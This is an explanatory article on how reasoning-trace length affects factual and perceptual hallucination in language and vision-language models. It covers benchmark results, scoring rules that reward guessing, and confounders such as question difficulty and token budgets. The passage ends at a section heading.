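# Whether longer chains of thought increase or reduce factual and perceptual hallucination

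## The question and the background it needs

Hallucinations are false or unsupported statements that a language model presents as true. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which improves their performance in mathematics and programming. Whether this reasoning also reduces hallucination, and whether its length matters, became disputed in early 2025, when two companies published seemingly contradictory results.

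The Chinese company DeepSeek tested its reasoning model, R1, on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions chosen to be hard for the older model GPT-4. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) reported that R1 answered 30.1% correctly, compared with 24.9% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same base. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison in *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?* and found a similar gap, 28.5% against 23.8%.

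On 16 April, OpenAI (2025) published the system card (the safety document that goes with a release) for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. On PersonQA, a set of questions about people, o3 hallucinated about twice as often as the earlier reasoning model o1.

| Test | Measure | o1 | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | Accuracy | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA | Hallucination rate | 16% | 33% | 48% |
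| SimpleQA | Accuracy | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA | Hallucination rate | 44% | 51% | 79% |

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do poorly because smaller models have less world knowledge. It observed that o3 makes more claims overall, and so more correct ones and more false ones, but left the cause to further research.

The contradiction is weaker than it looks. o3 was more accurate than o1 on both tests, so it also improved by DeepSeek's measure, the share of correct answers. DeepSeek gave no hallucination rate for R1, and a model that declines fewer questions can give both more correct answers and more wrong ones. DeepSeek's results were also mixed, since R1 scored lower than V3 on a Chinese version of SimpleQA (63.7% against 68.0%). PersonQA is an internal OpenAI test. Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about language models, could find no further details of it and wondered whether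 the figures deserved the headlines they got.

The two companies also made different comparisons. DeepSeek compared a reasoning model with one that does not reason at length, while OpenAI compared two reasoning models. Neither company varied the amount of reasoning within one model, so their results do not show how the length of reasoning affects hallucination.

### Tokens, traces and reasoning models

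A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Each new token depends on the user's question and everything the model has written so far. The reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a model generates before its final answer, and reasoning length is the number of tokens in that trace. A trace can be very short. In one example that DeepSeek used to prepare training data, the problem is to add 5 and 4, and the trace is a brief remark that the two numbers need adding and come to 9. On a hard mathematics problem, the trace may run to thousands of tokens.

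Almost any language model will write a short trace if a user asks it to go step by step. A reasoning model is trained to write a long trace before it answers, and developers use two kinds of training to do this.

In supervised fine-tuning, developers collect questions with good responses and adjust the model's parameters to make those responses more probable. If the responses contain long traces, the model learns to write long traces. For one stage of R1's training, DeepSeek assembled about 800,000 question-response pairs, averaging roughly 5,400 tokens each. The mathematical ones averaged about 6,100 tokens, and the general ones, which include factual questions and writing tasks, averaged about 1,400.

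Reinforcement learning needs no model response to copy. The model makes several attempts at a question, a scoring rule gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the better attempts more probable. DeepSeek sampled 16 attempts per question and judged each one against its group, by the formula

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_{16})}$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and std is the standard deviation. An attempt with a positive $A_i$ becomes more likely in future, an attempt with a negative one less likely.

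DeepSeek tried this without prior fine-tuning in a version called R1-Zero. The model was rewarded for a correct final answer and for putting the reasoning and the answer in their proper places, but not for length. Yet its average response grew steadily during training, presumably because longer attempts more often ended in a right answer. Accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent as at the start. The reward also didn't depend on whether the statements along the way were true. That matters less in mathematics, where a false step usually makes the final answer wrong, than it might for questions about people and dates.

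Developers combine the two kinds of training in different ways. Yao and colleagues distinguish models trained with fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning (such as R1), models trained with reinforcement learning only, and models trained with fine-tuning only, usually on traces from a stronger model (distillation). They found that factual accuracy differed among these routes. The intermediate versions of R1 show how much training alone can change a score. After fine-tuning on a small set of long traces, the model answered 17.8% of SimpleQA correctly. Its score rose to 28.2% after reinforcement learning, fell to 24.9% after another round of fine-tuning, and reached 30.1% after the final stage. These versions all write traces, yet their scores differ by as much as twelve points, compared with the five-point difference between R1 and V3.

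### How a model receives an image

A vision-language model takes an image as well as text. An encoder divides the image into small patches and converts them into vectors, the image tokens, each of which stands for one region of the picture. These go into the model's input along with the question. From there on the model generates text in the ordinary way. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Remember-R1*, write the process as

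$$P(Y \mid I, Q) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid I, Q, y_{<t})$$

where $I$ is the image, $Q$ the question, $Y$ the whole response of $T$ tokens, and $y_{<t}$ all the text that the model has generated before token $t$. The image and the question stay the same from the first token to the last. Only $y_{<t}$ grows.

The model draws on all this material through attention. At each step it assigns a weight to each earlier token, whether image or text, and the weights add up to one. Tokens with larger weights contribute more to the next word.

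Length could matter here because a longer trace gives the model more text to attend to instead of the image. Suppose that an image takes up 1,000 tokens and the question 50. Image tokens make up about 95% of the input when the trace begins, but only about a quarter of what the model can attend to after 3,000 tokens of reasoning. A model can give a few tokens a lot of weight, so these shares don't measure how much attention the image gets.

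*Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning* (2025) points out another advantage of text. A model that reasons about a written geometry problem keeps repeating phrases like "triangle ABC", and each repetition puts the given facts back near the end of the text. But the image normally enters only at the beginning. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) describes an experiment that reinserted the image at regular intervals, with some improvement in the results. Researchers call the suspected problem "visual forgetting", though the name can mislead, because the image tokens remain in the input throughout and the model may just use them less.

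According to OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini are exceptions because they can crop or transform an image while reasoning, which adds new visual input to the chain of thought.

### Factual and perceptual hallucination

A factual hallucination is a claim that contradicts facts about the world. Yao and colleagues give examples in which reasoning models got the details of other language models wrong. For instance, it is a factual hallucination to say that Qwen-2 has a version with 3.5 billion parameters, because no such version exists. The cleanest tests for factual hallucination use closed-book questions, which the model must answer from what it learned in training, without search or documents.

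A perceptual hallucination is a claim about an image that the image contradicts or does not support. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a reasoning model counted three people in a picture of four. This looks like misperception, which the paper separates from cases where the model relies increasingly on its language prior, meaning what text patterns alone make likely, regardless of the image. For example, a model with a strong language prior might report a fork beside a plate because forks often lie beside plates.

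A longer trace may affect factual and perceptual errors differently, so a finding about one need not carry over to the other. For a closed-book question, the evidence is in the model's parameters, and the trace may help to retrieve it. For a question about a picture, the evidence is in the input before reasoning begins, and a longer trace adds text but no new view of the picture, unless the system can crop and zoom.

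### Why more reasoning might help, or hurt

Longer reasoning might reduce hallucination by giving a model more chances to recall facts and check its answer. Asked for the birthplace of a minor politician, a model that has to answer at once may get it wrong, while one that first writes down the politician's party, region and contemporaries may then recall the birthplace more easily. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) calls this factual priming and reports good evidence for it. However, a model cannot recall what it never stored. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), reasoning recovered far more of the facts that models had stored but failed to recall directly than of the facts they had not stored. A model may also write "wait" partway through its reasoning and go back to correct a mistake that would have remained in a direct answer.

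The worry about longer traces starts from the same mechanism. Since every token becomes input for the next, a false statement early in the trace can affect everything after it. Gekhman and colleagues also found that traces containing invented intermediate facts were substantially more likely to end in a false answer. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) describes longer traces in which models fabricated details to support a claim they had already made, and then answered with too much confidence. For tasks with images, Liu and colleagues argue that the model relies less on the picture and more on its language prior as the trace lengthens.

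These opposing expectations can both be correct, because a model can recall a useful fact and invent another in the same trace. Experiments have to determine which effect is larger, for what kind of question and at what length.

### Three questions that people run together

To find out whether reasoning models hallucinate more than other models, one compares a model of each kind, as DeepSeek did with R1 and V3. Liu and colleagues did the same for images, comparing eight reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built on, and the reasoning models did worse on perception. Such a comparison may be enough for someone choosing between two products. But the models in each pair differ in training as well as in reasoning, and the extra training might have caused the errors even if the reasoning trace itself helped. The figures for o3 and o1 cannot be used for this comparison because both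 are reasoning models.

Researchers can test whether reasoning helps by switching it on and off in the same model. In hybrid models, a control token or an instruction does this without changing the parameters. Gekhman and colleagues tested three hybrids (Gemini-2.5-Flash, Gemini-2.5-Pro and Qwen3-32B) on closed-book questions, and all three produced correct answers more often with reasoning on. This is a much better comparison than one between two different models, but it only compares some reasoning with none, so it doesn't show how much reasoning is enough.

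Whether longer reasoning helps is a separate question from whether turning reasoning on helps, and the evidence on it is less favorable. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* tests 14 reasoning models on closed-book questions. For most of them, more reasoning did not consistently raise accuracy or lower hallucination, and for GPT-5 mini it increased hallucination. *Scaling Reasoning can Improve Factuality in Large Language Models* reports the opposite, a 2–8% gain in factual accuracy from more computation and larger token budgets, but its models were fine-tuned on reasoning traces from stronger models, with facts added from a knowledge graph. Both results may therefore be right for the models tested.

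Turning reasoning on could reduce hallucination even if extending it does not, because the first few hundred tokens might do all the useful recalling. The kind of reasoning may also matter, as well as the amount. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models with and without an explicit request to think step by step, and concluded that such models do not by default reason in the way that best retrieves their stored knowledge.

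The effect of length can also change direction as traces get longer. When Liu and colleagues lengthened the traces of models that answer questions about images, accuracy generally rose at first and then fell. Two researchers who each tested only two lengths could therefore correctly measure opposite effects in the same model.

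## Deciding what to count as a hallucination

Two researchers can also reach opposite verdicts from the same set of answers if they count different things. Suppose that a model takes a test of 1,000 closed-book questions twice, once with short reasoning and once with long, and gets these invented results:

| | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 400 | 440 |
| Wrong | 200 | 360 |
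| Declined | 400 | 200 |
| Accuracy | 40% | 44% |
| Hallucination rate | 20% | 36% |
| Answer rate | 60% | 80% |
| Error rate among attempts | 33% | 45% |

Accuracy, the share of all questions the model answers correctly, rose by four points, so longer reasoning helped on this measure. The hallucination rate, the share of all questions the model answers wrongly, nearly doubled. The error rate among attempts, which excludes questions the model declined to answer, also rose.

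The hallucination rate depends on how often the model answers and on how often its answers are wrong. With $R$ right answers and $W$ wrong ones out of $N$ questions,

$$\frac{W}{N} = \frac{R+W}{N} \times \frac{W}{R+W}$$

or, in words, hallucination rate = answer rate × error rate among attempts. For short reasoning this is 0.60 × 0.333 = 0.20, and for long reasoning 0.80 × 0.45 = 0.36. The higher answer rate alone would have raised the hallucination rate to about 27%, and so would the higher error rate alone. In this example the two matter about equally.

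The error rate among attempts compares different sets of questions. With long reasoning the model attempts 200 more, which are probably harder, since it declined them before. It might have answered the first 600 exactly as before and got 160 of the 200 new ones wrong, in which case longer reasoning made none of its existing answers worse. Checking this requires comparing the model's responses to each question in both settings. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* does this and finds that most changes in hallucination came from changes in the model's willingness to answer.

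Long reasoning adds 40 right answers and 160 wrong ones, so it is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does less than a quarter as much harm as a right answer does good. That is unlikely to be true of medical advice, though it might be true of a pub quiz.

### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests give a model no reason to say "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) consider tests that award one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so guessing scores better on average than "I don't know" whenever $p$ is above zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they looked at gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its rubric might still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer that contains hallucinations.

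There is a real case in OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a web post with the same title as the paper. On SimpleQA, o4-mini declined 1% of the questions, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini slightly ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors. (The April system card gave slightly different figures for o4-mini on the same test, so a gap of a few points between separately reported runs shouldn't carry much weight.)

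Kalai and colleagues propose to tell the model the price of an error. The prompt instructs it to answer only if it is more than $t$ confident, because a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero exactly when $p > t$. At $t = 0.5$ a wrong answer costs one point. Scored this way, short reasoning in the invented example earns 400 − 200 = 200 points and long reasoning 440 − 360 = 80, so the verdict by accuracy reverses. At $t = 0.75$ the cost is three points, both scores are negative, and a model that declined everything would beat them.

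Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, develop the proposal under the name "open rubric". They tried it on SimpleQA with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. When the prompt described scoring equivalent to a penalty of three or nine points per error, all four models scored below zero, which is worse than if they had declined every question. GPT-5-mini, which often abstains, also moved ahead of o4-mini in accuracy when the prompts spelled out the scoring.

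The wording of the prompt affects the measured hallucination rate. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* instructed most of its models to answer only when sure. With that instruction, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined more than 80% of the questions, so the paper dropped it for those two. Their results can still show how each model changes as its reasoning gets longer, but their hallucination rates aren't fairly comparable with those of the other twelve models.

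### What pass@k measures

Some researchers want to know whether a model can produce a fact at all, rather than how often it does. They use pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. If each sample is independent and right with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that answers a question correctly 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2% and a pass@100 of about 87% on that question. Researchers often estimate pass@k for a question by drawing $n$ samples, counting the $c$ correct ones, and computing $1 - \binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$, the chance that a random set of $k$ of those samples includes a correct one. They then average over questions.

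A gain at $k = 100$ shows that the model can produce a right answer to more questions when given 100 attempts. A user usually receives one answer, though, and someone who received a hundred would still have to work out which was correct. The measure does not penalize the 99 wrong answers or a failure to abstain.

Pass@1 and pass@100 can even move in opposite directions. On a two-question test, for example, a model using short reasoning might always get the first question right and never the second, so both scores are 50%. With long reasoning, it might get the first right 60% of the time and the second 10% of the time. Pass@100 then rises to almost 100% because the model can reach a fact it could not reach before, but pass@1 falls to 35%, so the user gets more wrong answers.

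A model can also succeed by luck when $k$ is large and there are few possible answers. A model that picks months at random has a more than 99.9% chance of naming a person's birth month at least once in 100 tries. For a question with thousands of plausible answers, such as the surname of an obscure prizewinner, a high pass@100 is much better evidence that the model has stored the fact.

### The tests for facts

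SimpleQA comes close to the accounting above. A language model compares each response with a reference answer and labels it correct, incorrect or not attempted. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* puts the dataset's error rate at about 3%, because of problems such as ambiguous questions and websites that disagree. The same faulty questions appear at every reasoning length, so they distort a comparison of lengths less than they distort the scores themselves. Google researchers later removed duplicates from the original and corrected doubtful reference answers to make SimpleQA Verified, a 1,000-question set that still separates incorrect answers from questions not attempted.

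FACTS Parametric has questions about things people commonly want to know, again to be answered without search. FRAMES has questions that require combining several facts with some reasoning. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* graded answers to both with SimpleQA's three labels, and its grader, GPT-4o-mini, disagreed with human annotators in only 2 of 300 sampled cases. A model can fail a FRAMES question even if it can recall every fact involved. If longer reasoning raises the score on FRAMES but not on SimpleQA, the model is probably combining facts better rather than recalling more of them.

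### The tests for images

Tests for perceptual hallucination differ more from one another.

| Test | What the model does | How the score works |
|---|---|---|
| CHAIR | Describes a photograph | Counts objects in the description that are absent from the photograph |
| POPE | Says whether a named object is present | Accuracy, precision and recall of the yes/no answers |
| HallusionBench | Answers linked yes/no questions about charts, illusions and altered images | Accuracy on single questions, with stricter scores for linked groups |
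| MMVP | Answers a two-choice question about each of two images that an encoder confuses | Credit only if both answers are right |
| MMHal-Bench | Answers 96 open questions | A GPT model rates each answer and judges whether it contains a hallucination |

CHAIR has two versions. The instance-level score is the share of mentioned objects that are not in the picture. The sentence-level score is the share of sentences that mention at least one such object, though for long descriptions researchers commonly treat the whole caption as the unit. Both scores cover only a fixed list of object types, so they don't detect wrong colours or counts.

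Grading questions in pairs or groups gives less credit for lucky guesses. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?*, tested LLaVA-1.5, an older vision-language model, on HallusionBench. With ordinary sampling, it answered about 40% of single questions correctly but only 11% of question pairs. On POPE, its accuracy was 83% when the absent objects were chosen at random and 77.5% in the adversarial version, which asks about absent objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. A strong language prior would mislead a model on such questions.

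The same paper shows how much results can depend on the choice of test. Its method, SAFE, compares the probability of each word with and without the image and penalises words the image does little to support. On MMHal-Bench, SAFE scored 3.55, more than twice the next-best method's 1.69. On CHAIR's sentence-level score, where lower is better, SAFE scored 53.0% and another method scored 50.5%. On HallusionBench, SAFE scored about the same as the others. Zhao, Wang and colleagues advise caution about the large gain on MMHal-Bench because it rests on one GPT judge and 96 answers, and the judge may favour SAFE's more cautious wording.

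POPE, HallusionBench and MMVP don't grade declining to answer separately, so they can't distinguish a model that misperceives from one that guesses. None of the five scores accounts for reasoning length. Liu and colleagues built RH-AUC to do this by measuring both reasoning and perception as traces lengthen.

### Errors in the trace and errors in the answer

All these tests grade the model's final answer. A trace may contain a false statement that the model later corrects or that doesn't affect the answer. Such a statement is harmless to someone who reads only the answer, but it matters to anyone who treats the trace as an explanation.

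In *MM-THEBench*, Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) graded the traces as well as the answers on 1,340 questions about images and videos. Gemini-2.5-Pro drafted the steps needed to reach each right answer, and human annotators corrected them. Qwen3-32B compared the traces of 14 reasoning models with these steps. On the image questions, fewer than 15% of the right answers had a hallucination in the trace, compared with more than 30% of the wrong ones. Perceptual hallucinations were the most common kind overall, but on their own they were less closely tied to wrong answers than reasoning errors were. A study that counted perceptual hallucinations in traces could therefore report a serious problem that users would hardly notice in the answers.

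Their results for one large model, Qwen3-VL-235B, show that these measures can diverge widely. The model answered 70.6% of the image questions correctly and scored 94 out of 100 for freedom from hallucination, but its step precision, the share of reasoning steps that were both correct and necessary, was only 23.4%. Step precision is low partly because unnecessary steps count against the model even when they are true. It therefore tends to fall as traces get longer, almost by definition, and shouldn't be used as evidence that length causes hallucination.

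Huang and colleagues also correlated a trace's hallucination rate with its length relative to the necessary steps. The correlations were weak for the five models they report, ranging from 0.05 to 0.12 for perception and from 0.05 to 0.23 for reasoning. Even a strong correlation would not show that longer traces cause more hallucination, because hard questions may produce both longer traces and more errors.

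There is also a practical obstacle, because the developers of o3, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 do not show users the full trace. Huang and colleagues instead asked these models to write out their steps in the response, but those steps may differ from the hidden reasoning and are, strictly speaking, part of the answer.

### Answer length is a separate variable

A paper's "response length" can mean the length of the trace, the answer, or both. The difference matters because a longer answer contains more claims that could be wrong. A model could reason for 5,000 tokens and reply with a single date, or reason briefly and write a page.

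In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how answer length affects factual accuracy in GPT-4o, which does not write a separate reasoning trace. They asked it for biographies of 183 people at lengths from 100 to 500 words, split the texts into single claims and automatically checked each claim against Wikipedia, then against Google results if Wikipedia did not support it. The check agreed with human annotators on 89% of 786 sampled claims. The share of supported claims fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as a virus, it fell from 98.1% to 96.9%.

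When the share of true claims falls by four points in a longer text, the number of false claims grows much faster than their share. If a biography five times as long contains five times as many claims, the true claims increase almost fivefold and the false ones more than eightfold. A reader who wants a reliable page will judge the longer text differently from one who wants no false statements at all.

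Zhao, Liu and colleagues then tested three explanations:

- Early errors might breed later ones. They put a false statement into the first sentence of each biography, and the sentences that followed were as accurate as before (91.2% against 90.8%).
- The accumulated text might itself cause errors. They had the model write between 100 and 400 words on a person's early life and then 200 words on the career, and the accuracy of the career section hardly changed (92.5% against 92.3%).
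- The model might run out of facts it knows well. Given 400 words to write, it was more accurate when it could divide them between two topics than when it had to spend them all on one. For early life and career, the figures were 88.3% and 86.0%.

They conclude that the third explanation, which they call facts exhaustion, is the main one. The evidence is decent, but it comes from one model. The second experiment is mildly reassuring about long traces because extra text before the answer did no harm, but that text was only a few hundred words of biography, which is very different from thousands of tokens of reasoning. A study of reasoning length should hold the length of the answer fixed. Otherwise, if a higher reasoning setting also makes a model write longer answers, the added errors may come from the longer answers rather than the trace.

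When answers do vary in length, researchers sometimes divide the hallucination score by length. *What Do Hallucinations Reveal About Multimodal Reasoning?* divides the sentence-level CHAIR score by the mean caption length, because SAFE writes shorter captions than several of the alternatives and might make fewer errors for that reason alone. For LLaVA-1.5, the paper compares SAFE with ordinary sampling and with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts and chooses the most probable. The last column below shows the paper's CHAIR scores divided by the caption lengths printed beside them.

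| Method | CHAIR, sentence level | Mean length | Normalised, as reported | Normalised, from the columns at left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 53.0% | 95.3 | 0.60% | 0.556% |
| Beam search | 56.2% | 102.6 | 0.62% | 0.548% |
| Sampling | 58.3% | 101.8 | 0.65% | 0.573% |

SAFE ranks first on the reported scores, but beam search ranks first on the recalculated ones. Zhao, Wang and colleagues may have counted length differently for the two sets of figures. Either way, SAFE's lead over beam search is too small to rely on. The paper also reports 16.0 hallucinated tokens per 100 for SAFE, 16.2 for beam search and 17.8 for sampling. However, the beam search and sampling figures are identical to those methods' instance-level CHAIR scores, which count false objects per 100 objects mentioned. A separate check in the paper found 115 hallucinated tokens among 9,397, or about 1.2 per 100.

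Another drawback of dividing a sentence-level score by length is that it favors long captions, because one false object is enough to count a whole caption as hallucinated and additional ones don't change the score. Suppose each sentence independently has a 10% chance of containing a false object. Then 41% of five-sentence captions and 65% of ten-sentence captions contain at least one. Dividing by the number of sentences gives 8.2% for the short captions and 6.5% for the long ones, even though their sentences are equally unreliable. Counting every false object and dividing by the number of words avoids this problem, as does giving both settings the same word limit.

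## Varying reasoning length and ruling out confounders

Studies of reasoning length need to compare longer and shorter traces, but every way of getting them also changes something else. The simplest way is to compare models that write at different lengths. Liu and colleagues report average lengths and accuracies for nine reasoning models on questions about images. Among the six models with 7 billion parameters, the two that wrote the most (163 and 188 tokens on average) were also the least accurate, at 55.7% and 59.2%. The other four scored between 60.3% and 63.3%. However, those two were also the only ones of the six whose developers had used supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. Either the length or the fine-tuning could explain the lower accuracy, and six models are too few to separate the two effects.

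### Why wrong answers tend to have longer traces

Comparing traces from a single model removes differences in training. In these comparisons, longer traces usually end in wrong answers more often than shorter ones. *Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) found that questions answered wrongly had longer traces on average, and suggested that these questions were probably harder and needed more steps. If so, difficulty causes both the length and the errors.

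This can be misleading. Suppose a model uses 100 tokens on each easy question and gets 5% of them wrong, and uses 1,000 tokens on each hard question and gets 40% wrong. A researcher then doubles the length of every trace.

| | Easy questions: tokens | Easy questions: errors | Hard questions: tokens | Hard questions: errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original traces | 100 | 5% | 1,000 | 40% |
| Doubled traces | 200 | 4% | 2,000 | 35% |

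Longer reasoning reduced errors on both kinds of question. But within each row, the longer traces have far more errors, so length and error still correlate positively across questions. Someone who saw only the first row might wrongly conclude that 900 extra tokens add 35 points of error.

Such correlations can be very strong. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) measured how well response length alone separates right answers from wrong ones in competition mathematics. On one set of problems the score reached 0.965, so a random right answer was shorter than a random wrong one about 96% of the time (chance would be 50%). On another set, the average was 0.872 for reasoning models and 0.878 for models without reasoning training, so the link between length and error doesn't depend on that training. Length is therefore a useful warning sign for problems of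 this kind, though the link weakened in all eight models outside the domain. The correlation doesn't show that a shorter trace would have produced a right answer.

The strength of the correlation also depends on how much more a model writes when items are harder. In *m2sv* (2026), a test in which models match maps to street-level photographs, Gemini 3 Pro wrote longer traces for harder items, while two fine-tuned versions of a small Qwen model wrote traces of nearly constant length. Difficulty alone could therefore make length look harmful in Gemini and harmless in the small models, even if length had no effect on errors in either case.

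### Comparing attempts at the same question

A model that answers the same question several times will usually write traces of different lengths, and comparing those attempts holds the question's difficulty fixed. *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) made this comparison and found that the shortest trace beat a random one by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 points on mathematics tests, depending on the model. The longest trace did worse than a random one by 5.4 to 18.8 points across all the tests. *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (2025) ranked solutions to each question by length and also found no gain from longer ones. On harder problems, accuracy sometimes fell with length, and *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling* (2025) found the same on the hardest level of a mathematics test.

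These results are good evidence that, given several attempts, one should prefer a short one. They are weaker evidence that the extra tokens did harm, because some attempts go wrong early and need more tokens to correct. Suppose that 70 of 100 attempts at a question start well, take 200 tokens and are right 90% of the time. The other 30 start with a mistake. Only 10% of them would be right if they stopped at 200 tokens, but another 400 tokens of checking raises that to 50%. The long attempts are then right much less often than the short ones (50% against 90%), even though the extra tokens made them five times as likely to be right.

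Matching traces by length doesn't solve this either. *U-Space* (2026), a paper on measuring uncertainty in language models, notes that such comparisons are still observational. It therefore adds an experiment that lengthens a trace without adding information, while keeping the question and answer fixed. This can show whether a measure of uncertainty reacts to length itself, but because the answer is fixed, it can't show whether length makes the answer wrong. To test that, researchers have to change the length of the reasoning and let the model answer again.

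### Switches, effort settings and budgets

Turning reasoning on and off in a hybrid model changes its mode as well as the length of its reasoning. If developers trained the model mostly on examples with reasoning on, it might answer better in that mode regardless of what the trace contained. Gekhman and colleagues call this "ON/OFF bias". To control for it, they left reasoning on and replaced the trace with a single short, meaningless phrase.

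Prompts may also differ between the two modes. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* used one prompt for Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning off and another with reasoning on. The second prompt stated a token budget and told the model to use all of it, which could partly explain any difference between the modes.

Effort settings such as "low", "medium" and "high" can have a large effect on reasoning length. In the paper's experiments, o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at a higher effort setting. But a user can't see what else the setting changes. A model may have learned to check its answers more carefully at high effort, or to keep trying where it would otherwise have said "I don't know". Giving up less often would raise the answer rate, and possibly the hallucination rate, even if the extra tokens had no effect on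 the model's knowledge.

The length of a reasoning trace can differ from the thinking budget. With a budget of 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an average of 192 reasoning tokens on SimpleQA. When Claude Sonnet 4's budget was quadrupled, its average trace length nearly tripled. A graph of accuracy against budget can therefore misrepresent how much extra reasoning took place, so it is better to show the average number of tokens written at each setting.

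The sound comparison is between all the answers at one reasoning setting and all the answers to the same questions at another. Sorting individual answers by their actual length reintroduces difficulty as a confounder, because harder questions tend to have longer traces within any one setting.

### Traces that a limit cuts short

Small budgets can also force the model to answer before it has finished reasoning. On SimpleQA, the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose by more than six points as the budget went from 256 to 1,024 tokens, but rose no further at 2,048. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* attributes the gain to the small budgets often cutting the reasoning short, rather than to a benefit of longer reasoning that eventually runs out.

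One question from FRAMES asks who would have been prime minister when Princess Diana was ten if she had been born three years earlier. With 256 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro worked out that she would have been born in 1958, but then answered Harold Macmillan. With 512 tokens, it finished the calculation and correctly answered Harold Wilson. The experiment shows that interrupting a model is harmful, but it provides little evidence about whether a model that has finished would gain from continuing.

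Cutting a trace short can also raise or lower the hallucination rate. With a low budget, Flash declined 41.2% of the FRAMES questions and Pro declined 25.6%. Flash often abstained when its reasoning was incomplete, so a larger budget let it finish and turned some of those abstentions into wrong answers. Pro more often guessed, so a larger budget turned wrong guesses into right answers. When Pro's budget rose from 256 to 512 tokens, 71.5% of the responses that stopped being hallucinations became correct answers, and the rest became abstentions.

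The examples come from summaries of the reasoning rather than full traces, and a summary might end early for other reasons. But the levelling off above 1,024 tokens is what one would expect if most traces could finish within that limit. Researchers can check for this artefact by reporting how many traces reach the limit and comparing only settings where nearly all traces finish.

The same artefact occurs in mathematics. Budget forcing either cuts a reasoning trace off at a limit or extends it by appending "Wait" when the model is about to stop. It was introduced with s1, a model fine-tuned on 1,000 questions with long reasoning traces. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (Wu, 2025) tested cutting and extending separately on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition.

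To test cut-offs, Wu started with a token limit that each model rarely exceeded, then lowered it. Accuracy fell in all four models, including two that had not been trained on long traces. Models that normally wrote short solutions began to get previously correct answers wrong once the limit was about 100 tokens below what those answers had needed. By contrast, s1 could still answer correctly with only a third of its original output, probably because its long traces were very redundant.

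These results rise with the limit, but they only cover traces up to the model's usual length, because a cut-off can only remove reasoning that the model would have done anyway. They therefore don't show whether the apparent benefit of more reasoning extends to longer traces than usual. Wu also changed the prompt for every model except s1, obtaining the early answers with an instruction to answer directly and without reasoning.

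### Appending "Wait"

Extending traces with "Wait" produced much smaller effects. On a test of 30 problems, where each problem is worth 3.3 points, adding "Wait" twice raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 28.3% to 30% and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's from 15.6% to 18.9%. A version of Qwen trained on R1's traces stayed at 77.8%.

Most of the added text was of little use. Depending on the model, 70% to 99% of answers stayed the same after the first "Wait". After the second, DeepSeek-V3 repeated its previous response word for word in 86.7% of cases. Some answers switched back and forth. Asked whether 9.11 or 9.8 is larger, one model first chose 9.11, corrected itself after one "Wait", and returned to 9.11 after the next. The word "Wait" may contribute to this switching, since it suggests that something in the answer is wrong.

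*Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* lengthened the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Qwen3 models on factual questions by appending "Wait" up to 12 times. If these models also mostly repeated themselves, their flat accuracy shows only that repetition doesn't help them recall facts. They might still benefit from spending the same number of tokens on recalling something new.

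### Steering and filler traces

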